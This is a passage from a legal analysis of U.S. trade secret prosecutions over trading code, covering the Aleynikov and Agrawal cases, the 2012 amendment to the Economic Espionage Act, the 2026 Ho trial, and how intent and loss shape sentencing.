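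But the first half understates what Jacobs decided. He wrote that Aleynikov's conduct "did not constitute an offense" under the EEA and that the indictment was therefore insufficient, which goes further than finding fault with the instructions. The two indictments were almost the same. Each accused the defendant of taking a secret "related to and included in" a product, and described the secret as code for the employer's high-frequency trading business. The only apparent reason that this wording failed to describe a crime in Aleynikov's case but was adequate in the other is that Aleynikov's prosecutors had said which product they meant.

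Goldman used its code to trade securities, just as Société Générale did. On Raggi's reading, prosecutors could have charged Aleynikov successfully for the same upload if they had named the shares as the product. Gruenstein (2013), in *'Agrawal' Allays Concerns About Trade Secret Protection*, described the difference between the cases as one of pleading. The rulings are logically consistent, since one concerns trading systems and the other securities, but in practice the later ruling removed most of the protection that the earlier one had given to people who stole trading code.

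Raggi had the better reading of "related to". She pointed out that the congressional reports list bid estimates and production schedules among the secrets Congress wanted to protect, and neither of these makes a product. Pooler listed the same examples and claimed that they fit her narrower reading, but she explained only the manufacturing specifications and fermentation processes, which do fit. Pooler was closer to the truth about the effect of the ruling, however. A trucking company's private route-planning software is related to trucks, which some other company has made and sold. If that is enough, the limit Jacobs found in the product clause excludes almost nothing.

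The standard of review also helps to explain why the two men fared differently. Aleynikov's lawyers had attacked the product clause before trial, so the appeals court examined it afresh. Agrawal's lawyers did not, although Cote had ruled on the argument in the same federal district two months before his trial. They focused on what he intended when he took the code home, a choice Rakoff called "a calculated strategic call". Had they objected, the prosecutors would probably have had to say what the product was, and they might have chosen the trading system. Because they did not, the plain-error standard applied and Agrawal had to show that the vagueness had mattered. He could not do so after admitting under oath that he had copied the code and shared some of it with Tower. Raggi's willingness to overlook an indictment that never named a product depends on that standard, but her conclusions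 about securities and "related to" do not.

The decision made little difference to how long Agrawal spent in prison. Gruenstein noted that Agrawal had been released in November 2012, more than eight months earlier.

### What Congress changed

Congress acted on Calabresi's request within the year. The Senate passed the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012 on November 27, the House passed it on December 18, and President Obama signed it ten days later. The act's only operative sentence replaced the product clause.

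| Part of the test in section 1832 | Old wording, 1996 to 2012 | New wording, from December 28, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| How the secret must be connected | "related to or included in" | "related to" |
| What it must be connected to | "a product" | "a product or service" |
| How that must be connected to interstate or foreign commerce | "produced for or placed in" | "used in or intended for use in" |

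Fahey's 2018 opinion in the New York case quotes the new wording when describing the 2012 ruling, which can confuse readers because Jacobs was interpreting the old wording.

The bill's supporters had Goldman's system in mind. Senator Patrick Leahy, its sponsor, said the new language would cover code that was not for sale but belonged to a trading system "used in interstate commerce every day", according to Orrick's *President Obama Signs into Law the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act* (2013). In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record (2012), Lamar Smith, who managed the bill, called the ruling "a dangerous loophole" and quoted Calabresi's opinion. Sheila Jackson Lee said companies spend time and money on software for their own use and would have less reason to do so if others could take it.

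Members disagreed slightly about whether they were changing the law or explaining it. Jackson Lee said the bill would restore the scope Congress originally intended, while Bobby Scott said it would close a gap. The word "Clarification" in the title supports Jackson Lee's description, but a later Congress cannot settle what an earlier one meant. Pooler argued that the change would have been needless if the old wording already covered cases like Agrawal's, while Raggi cited the amendment as Congress's rejection of the 2012 reading. Both agreed that the court had to apply the old wording to Agrawal, because the Constitution does not allow a new criminal law to apply to earlier acts. For the same reason, the amendment could not revive the federal case against Aleynikov.

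### What section 1832 covers now

If Aleynikov had uploaded the code in 2013, the product clause would not have helped him. Goldman used its trading system on national exchanges every day, and the code was related to the system because it was part of it. Prosecutors could treat the system as the product, as they did in 2010, whether or not Goldman meant to sell it. The same reasoning applies to Agrawal and the bank's two systems. A court would not have to treat the traded shares as the product, so the disagreement between Raggi and Pooler matters mainly for thefts before the amendment.

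The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Congress Broadens Federal Criminal Trade Secrets Statute* that section 1832 now clearly covers software that a company develops and uses only internally, if the software helps in any way to sell products or services. The words "intended for use" also protect a system that a firm is still testing. Congress also added services to the section, which closes another possible gap. Several law journal articles had argued that the old wording left out secrets related purely to services, and Aleynikov's lawyers had mentioned this possible gap to Cote.

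According to the same articles, it left out "negative know-how", or knowledge of what does not work. A trading firm may have a long list of signals it tested and rejected, and the list would save a rival months of research. Nobody uses a rejected signal in commerce or intends to. But a prosecutor could argue that the list is related to the system the firm does use, since it shows what the firm left out and why. That argument should succeed on Raggi's broad reading of "related to", which the amendment kept, but it might not on Pooler's.

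Congress still did not use the phrase "affecting commerce", so Jacobs's point about that phrase could come up again in a case about something that affects commerce without being used in it. The U.S. Supreme Court read the words "used in" fairly strictly in *Jones v. United States* (2000), when it held that a federal arson law did not apply to an ordinary private home. A live trading system that sends orders to exchanges is used in commerce even under this strict reading.

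Prosecutors can avoid some of these questions by charging every alternative at once. The Justice Department's *Indictment* of Xiaorong You and Liu Xiangchen alleges a conspiracy in 2017 and 2018 to steal secrets that had cost about $120 million to develop. It describes a secret as related to "a product and service used in and intended for use in" commerce. Agrawal's indictment had combined the old alternatives in the same way. This lets prosecutors choose their theory later, but it can leave a defendant unsure which product the allegedly stolen secrets relate to, so a defense lawyer who remembers Agrawal's appeal would ask before the trial.

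The 2012 commerce wording was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026. The notes in the Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* list only one later amendment to section 1832, from 2016, which raised the maximum fine for organizations from $5 million to the greater of $5 million or three times the value of the stolen secret.

Recent proposals concern section 1831 instead. In *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*, Ritti (2026) reported in August that Congress was considering changing language in the EEA that had frustrated the Justice Department. One bill, introduced by Representative John Moolenaar on July 20, would treat any company based in a designated foreign adversary as an instrument of that country's government (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar's bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft*, 2026). Prosecutors currently must show that a foreign government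 substantially owns, controls or dominates the company. Under the bill, an engineer who took trading code to a privately owned fund in China could be charged under section 1831, which carries the longer sentence. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the code was connected to commerce, because section 1831 has never required it.

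## What the firm owns and what the engineer may carry away

A 2012 amendment extended section 1832 to in-house trading systems, so an engineer charged under it now gains little by arguing that his employer never sold the code. He can still argue that what he took was not the firm's secret because the code was public, he wrote it himself, or any good engineer in the field knows the same things. These arguments depend on what he knew, where he learned it, and what rival firms already knew, whereas a judge can decide what "goods" means from a statute and earlier cases.

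### Files, notes, memory and skill

An engineer who leaves a trading firm might take copies of its files, or notes that paraphrase them. He will also remember some of the designs he worked on, whether he wants to or not, and he will have become better at his job.

The program that trades on the price gap between stocks A and B might sell A when it costs ten cents more than two shares of B. An engineer who remembers the ten-cent threshold has carried away part of the design. If rival firms don't know the threshold, it can be the employer's secret whether it is in the source code, in a written note or in the engineer's head. An engineer who has learned how to test whether two stocks move together has acquired a skill, and no employer can own that test because it is in textbooks.

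Section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) punishes someone who "communicates" or "conveys" a secret as well as someone who copies it. A thief like the one Friendly imagined in *Bottone*, who memorized a formula, could therefore break this law by reciting it to a rival.

The federal law against trade secret theft does not cover an engineer's skill. In *United States v. Martin* (2000), the First Circuit wrote that section 1832 was "not designed to punish competition", even when a competitor relies on the know-how of a rival's former employees. The court said the section was designed to stop those employees from exploiting confidential information gained in their old jobs.

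Designs that an engineer remembers are the hardest to classify. Suppose he learns at work that one way of storing an order book is much faster than another. This is part of his trade if other firms know it too, but it may be a secret if only his employer has discovered it, through months of testing. He often cannot tell which, because he has seen the code of only one or two firms and the others hide theirs.

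### Aleynikov and open-source software

Much commercial software contains open-source components, which anyone may download, change and reuse on stated conditions. Goldman's trading system contained some, and Aleynikov at first told the FBI that he had taken nothing else. Michael Lewis made the most sympathetic case for him in *Flash Boys* (2014), a book about high-frequency trading. In Lewis's account, Aleynikov regularly adapted open-source software for Goldman and wanted to release his improved versions to the public, but his superiors told him that the bank now owned them. Lewis also invited people who knew the business to question Aleynikov over dinner, and they were far more sympathetic to him than the federal jury had been.

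The account helps explain why a programmer might think of such files as partly his own. Goldman's position was ungenerous, but it had a legal basis. The common open-source licenses require a company to share its changes to a program, if at all, only when it distributes the program to others. Goldman used its versions internally, so it could keep the changes secret. If Goldman had broken a license in some other way, the original authors could have complained, but Aleynikov would not have gained a right to the rest of the trading system.

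Jacobs noted in the federal appeal that the open-source software Aleynikov took was mixed in with the bank's own code, and that substantially more of the uploaded files contained proprietary code. Aleynikov may have copied whole folders to avoid hours of sorting, which fits his later statement that he had taken more than he intended, but it does not explain why similar code then appeared at Teza.

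The dozen or so design decisions that Navin Kumar recognized there as his own are not conclusive. Engineers who solve the same problem often make the same choices, and any program that keeps an order book must find the best price quickly. A dozen shared decisions would be weak evidence if each were standard in the industry. Kumar was also judging a program he thought derived from his own. The file comparison by the district attorney's analyst is stronger evidence, because programmers working independently rarely write nearly identical code.

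Even if Teza's founder told the truth when he denied hiring Aleynikov to get Goldman's code, the files could still have come from Goldman. The jury in the state case heard the evidence about the files in 2015, a year after Lewis's book appeared.

According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Aleynikov essentially admitted at that trial that he had downloaded Goldman's source code. By then his lawyers focused less on open-source software than on whether the copy was tangible and whether he had acquired a "major portion" of the code's economic value.

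### Agrawal's handwritten notes

Agrawal gave Tower's programmers handwritten notes rather than the printouts. Raggi wrote that the notes included mathematical information derived from Société Générale's code, and that Agrawal labeled this information "what is done in DQS". Dominic Thuillier, who had written that code, told the jury that the notes described the system's real-time calculations in detail and in plain English.

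A secret calculation is still secret when it is described in English instead of code. Tower had its own programmers, who might have found a clear account of the calculations more convenient than a thousand pages of another firm's code. Agrawal had also promised not to disclose the bank's confidential "information", a term that covers more than documents.

His case also shows how much a trader can carry in his head. When he first told Tower that he completely understood his strategy, he did not yet have the DQS code and had run the system for only about two months. If he had taken only that experience to Tower, the bank would have had to prove which parts of the new system came from its secrets and which from his training. But he started printing code five days after making that claim, which suggests that he understood the strategy less completely than he had said.

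### The charges against Richard Ho

The clearest recent dispute over who owns trading code is *United States v. Ho*, which went to trial in Manhattan in November 2026. The defendant, Cheuk Fung Richard Ho, is a computer scientist who worked for Headlands Technologies, a quantitative trading firm in Chicago. FBI agents arrested him in Los Angeles, and prosecutors announced the indictment in January 2025, as Legal Newsline's *Trader charged with stealing trade secrets from former employer* (2025) reported. The indictment contains one count of theft of trade secrets and one of attempted theft, according to Investment Executive's *Quant trader accused of stealing code*. Prosecutors say Headlands spent years and more than $1 billion developing the code, and that Ho used his access to it to build a trading system for a firm he had secretly started in 2021.

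Headlands had already sued Ho in Chicago in 2023. Dolmetsch (2025), in *Quant Firm’s $1 Billion Code Is Focus of Rare Criminal Case*, described both the lawsuit and the criminal case. According to the lawsuit, Ho joined Headlands in July 2019, earning more than $1 million a year, founded his own firm, One R Squared, in the spring of 2021, and left Headlands that August. Prosecutors say One R Squared began trading in Chinese markets in the spring of 2022 and later moved to two large futures exchanges, CME and ICE.

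The alleged secrets are what Headlands calls "atoms" and "alphas". An atom is a specific function, and an alpha is a model that combines atoms to predict prices from live data. In an example Headlands invented for the court, an alpha finds that futures on precious metals beginning with "P" usually fall at 2:30 p.m. on Tuesdays and recover by 2:32. The firm's system would sell platinum and palladium at 2:29 and buy them back at 2:31. An engineer who had learned about such a dip at Headlands could not take it to a competitor, at least while others in the market didn't know about it.

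Tower Research Capital, which had tried to hire Agrawal, employed Ho from 2012 to 2015. Headlands alleges that Tower put $15 million into One R Squared in return for trading strategies that it "knew or should have known" would come from Headlands' intellectual property. Headlands did not name Tower as a defendant, and prosecutors have not accused Tower of wrongdoing. Tower told the court in Chicago that Headlands had "no evidence" that Tower's code contained any of Headlands' code. It also objected to a subpoena for information about its own trading, arguing that the value of its secrets would "dissipate almost instantly" if a competitor saw them. A judge dismissed part of the original lawsuit but let Headlands file a revised version, which is on hold until the criminal case ends.

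### What it means that he wrote the code

Ho pleaded not guilty. In September 2025 one of his lawyers told the trial judge, Jeannette Vargas, that Ho said he had written the source code himself, according to *Quant Prosecuted for Stealing Source Code from Headlands Has SDNY Trial Set* (Lee, 2025). Lee covers the courthouse for Inner City Press and posts condensed accounts of hearings as they happen, not transcripts.

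If Ho wrote the code for One R Squared without using Headlands' secrets, he has a complete defense, because the law allows independent derivation. If he wrote it as part of his job at Headlands, the firm would probably own it despite his authorship, just as Citadel owned the files that Sahil Uppal wrote there. The dates make it harder to tell which case applies, because Headlands says Ho ran his own firm for several months while still on Headlands' payroll.

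Ho's authorship of the original code could also explain why the two firms' programs look alike. A programmer who writes two programs for the same purpose may, out of habit, choose similar names and structures without consulting the first. Resemblance is therefore weaker evidence against the original's author than it would be against a stranger. But prosecutors and Headlands also allege that Ho copied code directly and then made cosmetic and formatting changes to hide it. If they can prove this, it would be strong evidence against him, because someone who wrote the second program from scratch would have had little to disguise.

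The defense also planned to argue that atoms and alphas are not trade secrets. David Meister, who leads the defense, wrote that trading code is not like the recipe for Coca-Cola but "like an open can of Coke, it quickly goes stale". This is a good reason to doubt the code's lasting value, but the law does not require a secret to last. An alpha that would be worthless in a year could still be valuable on the day somebody copied it. The argument is stronger if One R Squared really began trading in the spring of 2022. That was at least six months after Ho left, so anything he had copied would have been useful only if it still worked or he could update it.

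### Sixty-one snippets

Prosecutors had seized 15 terabytes of One R Squared's files from Amazon's cloud service by September 2025. Most of this must be something other than source code, such as market data, since the half-million lines that Aleynikov uploaded compressed to less than twenty megabytes. Vargas asked whether the government could search the files with AI, and a prosecutor said it did not yet have that ability. Ho's lawyer complained that the government had given the defense only 61 snippets of code.

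Section 1832 does not require the theft of a whole system, so a few distinctive fragments could be enough to convict an engineer. But a defendant who sees only fragments can't easily show that they are commonplace or that the code around them is different. He also can't prepare a defense if prosecutors can decide during the trial which parts of a billion-dollar system were the secret.

Ho spent much of 2026 trying to get more detail. In January, according to Law360's *USA v. HO*, Vargas held that his subpoena to Headlands was enforceable and said she would specify what the firm had to hand over. Bloomberg Law's *Quant Fails to Get $1 Billion Source-Code Theft Charge Tossed* (2026) reported that he also asked her to dismiss the indictment, arguing that it described the code too vaguely for him to defend himself. On June 1 she refused, but ordered prosecutors to share information about the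 code they said he had stolen. In August she denied his request for a bill of particulars, which would have spelled out the charge more exactly, partly because she found the indictment detailed enough.

The rulings are a reasonable compromise. An indictment is public, so prosecutors cannot print the secret in it, but they can describe the secret to the defense privately.

The count of attempted theft may let prosecutors avoid the problem. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), which concerned an alleged plot to buy the process for making a cancer drug, the Third Circuit held that a person can be guilty of attempting to steal a trade secret if he believes the information is one, even if it is not. The defendants therefore had no right to see the real process before trial. That decision does not bind a court in New York. It also applies less well to Ho's case, because prosecutors charged him with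 a completed theft too, and for that charge they must prove that a secret existed.

### What similar code proves

Vargas held hearings in September 2026 on whether the two sides' experts could testify. Lee (2026), in *Extra*, reported the testimony of Lena Loewenstine, an FBI employee who had worked in reverse engineering at the National Security Agency and said she had spent 30,000 hours writing code. She had compared names, keywords and other specific elements in Headlands' and One R Squared's files, and concluded that One R Squared's code derived from Headlands'. She likened the files to two textbooks with the same chapters and sections, whose sentences had the same meaning.

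One of her examples was the fraction one third. Both programs wrote it as a decimal with fifteen threes, although a programmer could stop after any number of digits. Lee reports her saying that the developers had made exactly the same choices 32 times.

Such details can be better evidence of copying than large similarities. Two programs that trade the same futures must share some features, but they don't need to write one third with fifteen threes. The detail would be weaker evidence if ordinary software produced it. Microsoft Excel, for example, keeps fifteen significant digits, so two people who each pasted one third from a spreadsheet could end up with the same number.

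How much the 32 matches prove also depends on whether they were independent. If two programmers would make the same choice half the time, the chance that they would agree on 32 independent choices is about one in four billion. If a single habit, such as pasting from a spreadsheet, caused all 32 matches, the chance is still one in two. To weigh the matches, a juror would need to know how many different kinds of choice they included and how many choices the expert had compared without finding a match.

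Loewenstine said that Headlands had chosen the files she received. This was practical, because the firm knew which code it considered valuable. But if it chose the files that looked most alike, the comparison would overstate how similar the two systems were as a whole. Under questioning by Ho's lawyer, she said that she had no education in financial trading and did not know what "HFT" stood for. She could recognize copied text without knowing about trading, but to say whether other trading firms write the same code, she would need that knowledge or have to rely on someone who had it.

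According to Lee, Vargas said the key was whether the code was unique or whether twenty or so other firms used it. Ho's expert, Mark Hendricks, apparently meant to testify that some of the code was in textbooks, and Vargas wanted him to say which code and which textbook. She told the defense to go through his evidence one file at a time or lose him as a witness.

Her demand was sensible, because a general claim that "everybody does this" is as hard to check as a general claim that everything is secret. But an alpha that combines atoms in an unfamiliar way may still be a secret even if rivals commonly use each atom, so the defense could show that many individual files were not secret and still lose the case.

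Hendricks also had difficulties with nondisclosure agreements, which may be a common problem for defendants in such cases. The best witness on whether twenty firms use a technique is someone who has worked for several of them, but that person has usually promised each firm not to reveal its methods.

### Showing a secret to a jury

Jurors need to see some of the code to decide whether it is secret or whether someone copied it. Section 1835 of the EEA therefore requires judges to protect the confidentiality of trade secrets during a case, as far as the ordinary rules of procedure and evidence allow. It also lets the owner explain to the judge, in a sealed filing, why the information should stay confidential. Vargas used this provision in August 2026 to let a company or person called "Nonparty-1" file a declaration supporting closing the courtroom.

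The prosecutors had asked the judge to close the courtroom for parts of the trial and of the expert hearings. Both Ho and Lee objected, so Lee took part in the dispute as well as reporting on it. The U.S. Constitution gives defendants a right to a public trial and the press and public a right to attend.

Federal appeals courts have set limits on closing a courtroom. During the Covid pandemic, a trial judge in California let the public follow a case only by audio. In *United States v. Allen* (2022), the Ninth Circuit treated this as a total closure and examined whether an overriding interest made it essential and whether the judge had considered reasonable alternatives. The Fourth Circuit applies a more relaxed test when a judge excludes only some people for a limited time, according to Carolina Journal's *Court rejects new trial for NC man convicted after courtroom closing*. But the Fourth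 Circuit also held that a violation of the right to a public trial automatically requires a new trial. Neither case involved trade secrets or binds a judge in New York, but they show that prosecutors who ask for too much secrecy risk losing a conviction on appeal.

On September 1 Vargas allowed a limited closure, "as narrowly tailored as reasonably possible under the circumstances". At the hearing the next day, she asked the lawyers to refer to confidential matters only indirectly, and the code files went into evidence under seal. The lawyers and witness were supposed to view the code on private screens. When the screens did not work as intended, a prosecutor asked that the spectators move to the jury box, where they could not see the screens. Lee pointed out that this would be impossible at trial because the jurors would be sitting there.

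Closing the courtroom for a few minutes is simpler than hiding screens, but spectators then miss the explanation as well as the code. Sealed exhibits and indirect language let them hear most of the argument, though they cannot check it. Spectators at Loewenstine's testimony could learn about the fifteen threes but not what Headlands used the number for.

The trial date moved from July to September and then to November 2, because the judge needed more time to decide whether a defense witness could testify, Law360 reported in *Quantitative Trader's Trade Secret Trial Pushed To November*. She had meanwhile refused to exclude Loewenstine and another government expert (Lee, 2026, *Court Closure Trial*). Ho's side told the jury that he had used no secret recipe at his new venture, according to Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial*. The trial was still under way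 on November 10.

### Jane Street and the strategy in two traders' heads

Prosecutors in Ho's case could compare two sets of files. The trading firm Jane Street could not make such a comparison in its April 2024 lawsuit, because the dispute was about what two of its former traders knew, not code they had copied. Jane Street sued the traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, and the hedge fund they had moved to, Millennium Management, accusing them of using a confidential strategy the two men had learned at Jane Street.

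As its main evidence, Jane Street said that its profits from the strategy had fallen by about half in March 2024, soon after the traders began work at Millennium. Headlands makes a similar claim in its lawsuit, saying that One R Squared was making the same trades before Headlands could. One would expect a sudden fall in profits if a rival had started using the same strategy, but also if a rival had found the opportunity independently or the market had changed. The timing supported Jane Street's suspicion but could not show which ideas the traders were using.

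Millennium and the traders denied taking any trade secret and argued that the men were using their own skill and experience. The parties settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the strategy was a secret. Dolmetsch notes that trading firms often settle such lawsuits quietly or take them to arbitration, which is one reason there is still little case law on remembered strategies.

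The lawsuit also exposed some of what Jane Street was trying to keep secret. The firm had blacked out the details in its public complaint, but lawyers revealed at an early hearing that the strategy involved options in India and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. Any competitor could then look for the same opportunity. India's securities regulator later wrote that press reports about the case had led it to examine Jane Street's trading. In July 2025 the regulator temporarily barred the firm from the market for alleged manipulation, which Jane Street denies.

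### How far an employer's claim should reach

Employers have a strong argument when an engineer takes files. He can use all his skill at a new firm without the files, and the old firm paid for the research they contain. If the law did not protect that research, firms would have to show each engineer as little of their code as possible, which would make the work slower and less interesting.

Much the same is true of notes that someone writes from the files to help a rival, as Agrawal did. An AI assistant's summary, like the one at issue between Cubist and Xin Jin, should be treated the same way if the purpose was to rebuild the firm's research elsewhere.

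Engineers have the better argument about what they remember. Ernest Chan, a veteran quantitative trader, told Dolmetsch that people in his field often take only the concept, and "You can't stop people from using the concept that is in their mind." This overstates the law, since a concept can be a trade secret, but he is right about the practical difficulty. An engineer cannot unlearn a design and may not know that it is unusual. If he could go to prison for guessing wrong, he would be wise never to work for a competitor, and his employer would gain a permanent hold over him that he never agreed to.

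Employers can object that a rule protecting what people remember would reward those with good memories. A short formula can be worth more than thousands of lines of infrastructure code, and a trader can memorize it in a minute. The objection is serious, but it mostly concerns people who set out to memorize a secret. A court can look for evidence of that, such as study notes or an offer to reproduce a named system for a share of its profits. It has much less evidence to consider when someone just does his new job the way he learned to do his old one.

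For those cases, paid leave is a better remedy than prosecution. Many trading firms pay departing employees to stay away from competitors for months or years. If Meister is right that trading code becomes outdated quickly, a year's leave would protect most of the value of a remembered signal, and nobody would have to decide what the engineer remembered. It would protect infrastructure designs less well, because they change more slowly. Leave also keeps skilled people idle, and some states, including California, generally refuse to enforce noncompete agreements.

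Congress took a similar view of memory in the Defend Trade Secrets Act. A judge may order a former employee not to use a secret, but may not stop him from taking a new job. Any conditions on that job must be based on evidence that the employee threatens to misuse the secret, "not merely on the information the person knows".

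## Intent, loss and punishment

Aleynikov, Agrawal and Pu all admitted copying their employers' files. The courts still had to decide what each man intended to do with them, because copying a trade secret is a crime only when done for a purpose specified by law. After a federal conviction, the judge also had to assign a dollar value to the code, which could add years to the recommended sentence.

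### What counts as criminal intent

Section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) requires prosecutors to prove two mental elements. The defendant must have intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, including himself. He must also have intended the offense to injure the owner or known that it would. At his sentencing, Aleynikov told Cote that he "never meant to cause Goldman any harm", according to McCool's *Ex-Goldman computer programmer gets 8 years prison*. That would not have been a defense if he knew that harm would follow.

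The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, read both elements broadly in *United States v. Jin* (2013). Federal agents had stopped Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola employee, at an airport with thousands of company documents and a one-way ticket to China. According to Crowell & Moring's *Circuit Court Opinion Confirms Broad Scope of Federal Criminal Trade Secrets Statute* (2013), the court held that prosecutors did not have to prove she meant to pass the documents on, and that the injury could be something other than competitive harm. Williams later cited the case for the idea that a company may be injured when people discover that it cannot protect its secrets. On that view, nearly every theft that becomes known injures the owner, so the injury element excludes very few cases.

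New York's law on secret scientific material requires intent to appropriate the use of the material, which means intent to control its use permanently or for long enough to gain most of its value. Neither law requires intent to deprive, which means intent to make the owner lose the property permanently. Intent to deprive fits the theft of a car, but a person who copies trading code usually wants the original to stay in place, because a missing file would alert the firm.

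Suppose an engineer copies his employer's trading program so that he can run it at a new firm. He intends to convert the secret and to appropriate its use, but not to deprive his employer of it. If he only wants to keep a copy permanently as a souvenir of his work, he may still intend to appropriate its use under New York law, but it is doubtful that he intends to convert it, because nobody would profit. If he wipes the firm's only copy out of spite and keeps nothing, he intends to deprive the firm of the secret but not to convert it.

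According to Fahey, Aleynikov told the FBI that he wanted to inspect the files as someone might reread a college paper, which came close to claiming that he wanted a souvenir. A jury that believed this might have acquitted him under section 1832. This explanation did not help him in New York, where he conceded that he had meant to keep his copy.

### When Agrawal formed his intent

Agrawal admitted at his trial that he had taken the code home and shared some of it with Tower. He denied only that he had meant to steal it when he carried each stack of paper to New Jersey, claiming that he was still planning to work on it for the bank at the time.

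The argument relied on a basic rule of criminal law, that a person must have the guilty purpose when he does the forbidden act. The grand jury charged Agrawal with copying, printing and removing the code with intent to use it for himself and others. His lawyers argued that if he had no such intent when he left the office, he had not done what he was charged with.

Rakoff answered that neither the indictment nor the law required Agrawal to have the intent when he removed the code, since the indictment described conduct lasting from June 2009 to April 2010. He told the jurors that the intent could come later, as long as Agrawal formed it while he still held the code without permission. According to Raggi, Agrawal's lawyers did not dispute this reading of the EEA. They objected that it changed the charge the grand jury had approved, and the appeals court rejected the objection.

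Rakoff's answer fits the EEA because section 1832 covers communicating a secret as well as copying it. When Agrawal gave Tower's programmers his notes on DQS, he did something the law forbids, with a purpose he admitted. It would be harder to justify punishing an employee who took code home with permission, later thought about selling it, and did nothing. Rakoff's instruction on permission avoided that result, because an approved removal became unauthorized only when the employee began to use the secret.

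The timing mattered more to the charge under the National Stolen Property Act (NSPA), which requires a person to know that goods are stolen when he moves them across a border. If Agrawal's story was true, he was carrying the bank's paper for the bank's purposes when he crossed into New Jersey. The jury convicted him on that charge too, so it probably did not believe him. He had met Tower's representatives five days before he first printed the code.

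### Why keeping a copy was enough in New York

Conviser threw out the New York verdict in 2015 partly because prosecutors had not proved intent to appropriate. He found no evidence that Aleynikov had tried to sell the code, that Teza had hired him because he took it, or that Teza had earned anything from it.

Under state law, a person appropriates property if he controls it permanently, or for so long or in such circumstances that he gains the major portion of its economic value. Conviser had considered only economic value, but Richter held that it doesn't matter if the person intends to keep the property permanently. Someone who takes a season ticket in April and returns it in October has gained most of its value without keeping it. If he intends to keep it permanently, he appropriates it even if he never goes to a game. Richter noted that Aleynikov had hidden the transfer and never tried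 to return or delete the code.

On his final appeal, Aleynikov argued that appropriating a thing means taking it "to the exclusion of others", a phrase from a 1900 New York case. He said he had excluded nobody, because Goldman could still use its code. Fahey replied that larceny in New York requires intent to deprive or to appropriate, which implies that the two are different. He also pointed out that section 165.07 is about appropriating "the use of" secret material, which an owner and a thief can both use at once.

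The history of the law supports Fahey, because a requirement that the owner lose something would have excluded the blueprint photographers whom legislators wanted to punish. But under his reading, the intent element excludes few cases. It protects an engineer who copies code for a weekend's work and plans to delete it on Monday, but perhaps not one who keeps old files out of habit. The second engineer would have to rely on another part of the law, which exempts anyone with reasonable grounds to believe he had a right to make the copy. Aleynikov had no such grounds because of Goldman's rules.

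### What stolen code is worth

The court papers contain at least four measures of what trading code is worth. In the table, the banks' figures come from Raggi, Fahey and Richter, and the other firms' figures come from Williams and the U.S. Department of Justice.

| Measure | The two banks | Pu's employers |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | Société Générale: several million dollars | Tradeworx: $2.2 million. Citadel: $10.1 million |
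| Purchase price | Goldman: about $500 million in 1999 | Tradeworx: $16 million, in payments scheduled from 2010 to 2014 |
| Yearly earnings | Société Générale: over $10 million in revenue. Goldman: about $300 million in profit in 2009 | Citadel: no figure, but "significantly higher" than development cost |
| The thief's gain | Aleynikov: a raise of $800,000 a year. Agrawal: an offer of over $500,000 and a share of profits | Pu: a trading loss of about $40,000 |

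Goldman's figures are large partly because they cover much more than the files Aleynikov took, which contained only part of the code. The bank paid half a billion dollars for a whole company, ten years before the theft. Its $300 million profit came from a business that also needed capital, staff and connections to exchanges.

Development cost is easier to calculate. The manager of Pu's group at Citadel worked out who had created the secrets, how long they had worked on them and what they earned. But development cost can be a poor measure of value, because a firm can spend millions on a strategy that fails or find a good signal in an afternoon. Tradeworx spent $2.2 million developing the strategy and infrastructure code that Pu took, and sold the infrastructure code alone for about seven times as much.

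Development cost also measures what the thief saves, which may differ greatly from what the owner loses. A prosecutor at Pu's sentencing conceded that Citadel "didn't lose the value of its employees' salaries" and described the figure as the costs Pu had avoided.

The owner's loss depends on who has the copy. Suppose the program that trades A and B earns its firm $10,000 a day, and the strategy will work for another hundred trading days. If a rival as fast as the firm gets the code and wins half the trades, the firm loses $500,000. If the thief has only a home computer and an ordinary brokerage account, his orders will nearly always arrive too late, and the firm may lose nothing. Pu's lawyers, Flachsbart and colleagues, made this argument. Their expert had searched Pu's equipment and found none of the hardware needed for high-frequency trading.

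The thief's gain is also a poor measure of the owner's loss. Most of Aleynikov's raise may have been payment for his skill. The offer to Agrawal was tied more closely to the code. If Tower's copies had brought in $10 million a year, his share would have been $1 million to $2 million, less his part of the costs, but he was arrested before he could start.

### The loss figure in Pu's case

Federal judges begin with advisory sentencing guidelines, which convert the facts of a crime into an offense level and the level into a range of months in prison. For theft, the level rises with the owner's actual loss or the loss the thief intended, whichever is greater. When estimating the loss from a stolen trade secret, a judge may consider what the secret cost to develop. Orrick's *Proving “Loss” Under the Economic Espionage Act* (2016) notes that sentences under the act depend largely on the loss figure,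 although the owner has often lost nothing.

Both sides agreed that Pu's employers had suffered no actual loss. The probation officer therefore added up their development costs, $10,102,647 for Citadel and $2,192,250 for Tradeworx, and treated the total of $12,294,897 as the loss Pu had intended. The trial judge, Charles Norgle, accepted this.

Pu started at offense level 6. Norgle added two levels for sophisticated means, two for using a special skill and two for obstructing justice, then subtracted three because Pu had accepted responsibility and pleaded guilty early. The remaining levels depended on the loss. The table applies the 2014 guidelines to four loss figures for the same theft.

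| How the loss is measured | Amount | Levels added | Final level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeworx's sale price plus Citadel's development cost | $26.1 million | 22 | 31 | 108–135 |
| Both firms' development costs, as Norgle decided | $12.3 million | 20 | 29 | 87–108 |
| Tradeworx's development cost alone | $2.2 million | 16 | 25 | 57–71 |
| The defense's figure | $0 to $2,000 | 0 | 13 | 12–18 |

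The values in the last row add up to 9, but the final level is 13 because the guidelines raise the level to at least 12 for anyone who used sophisticated means, then add the other increases. The choice of loss figure moves the bottom of the sentencing range from one year to nine years.

Norgle thought the sentencing range he had calculated was too severe and sentenced Pu to 36 months. Pu appealed, and in February 2016 the Seventh Circuit vacated the sentence. Intended loss is the harm a defendant wants to cause, and Williams found no evidence that Pu wanted either firm to lose $12 million or any other amount, though she accepted that development cost was an easy figure to use. She contrasted him with someone who steals a credit card with a $20,000 limit and plans to spend up to it. That thief intends a loss of $20,000 even if the police catch him before he buys anything. Norgle had found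 no solid evidence that Pu had any larger plan.

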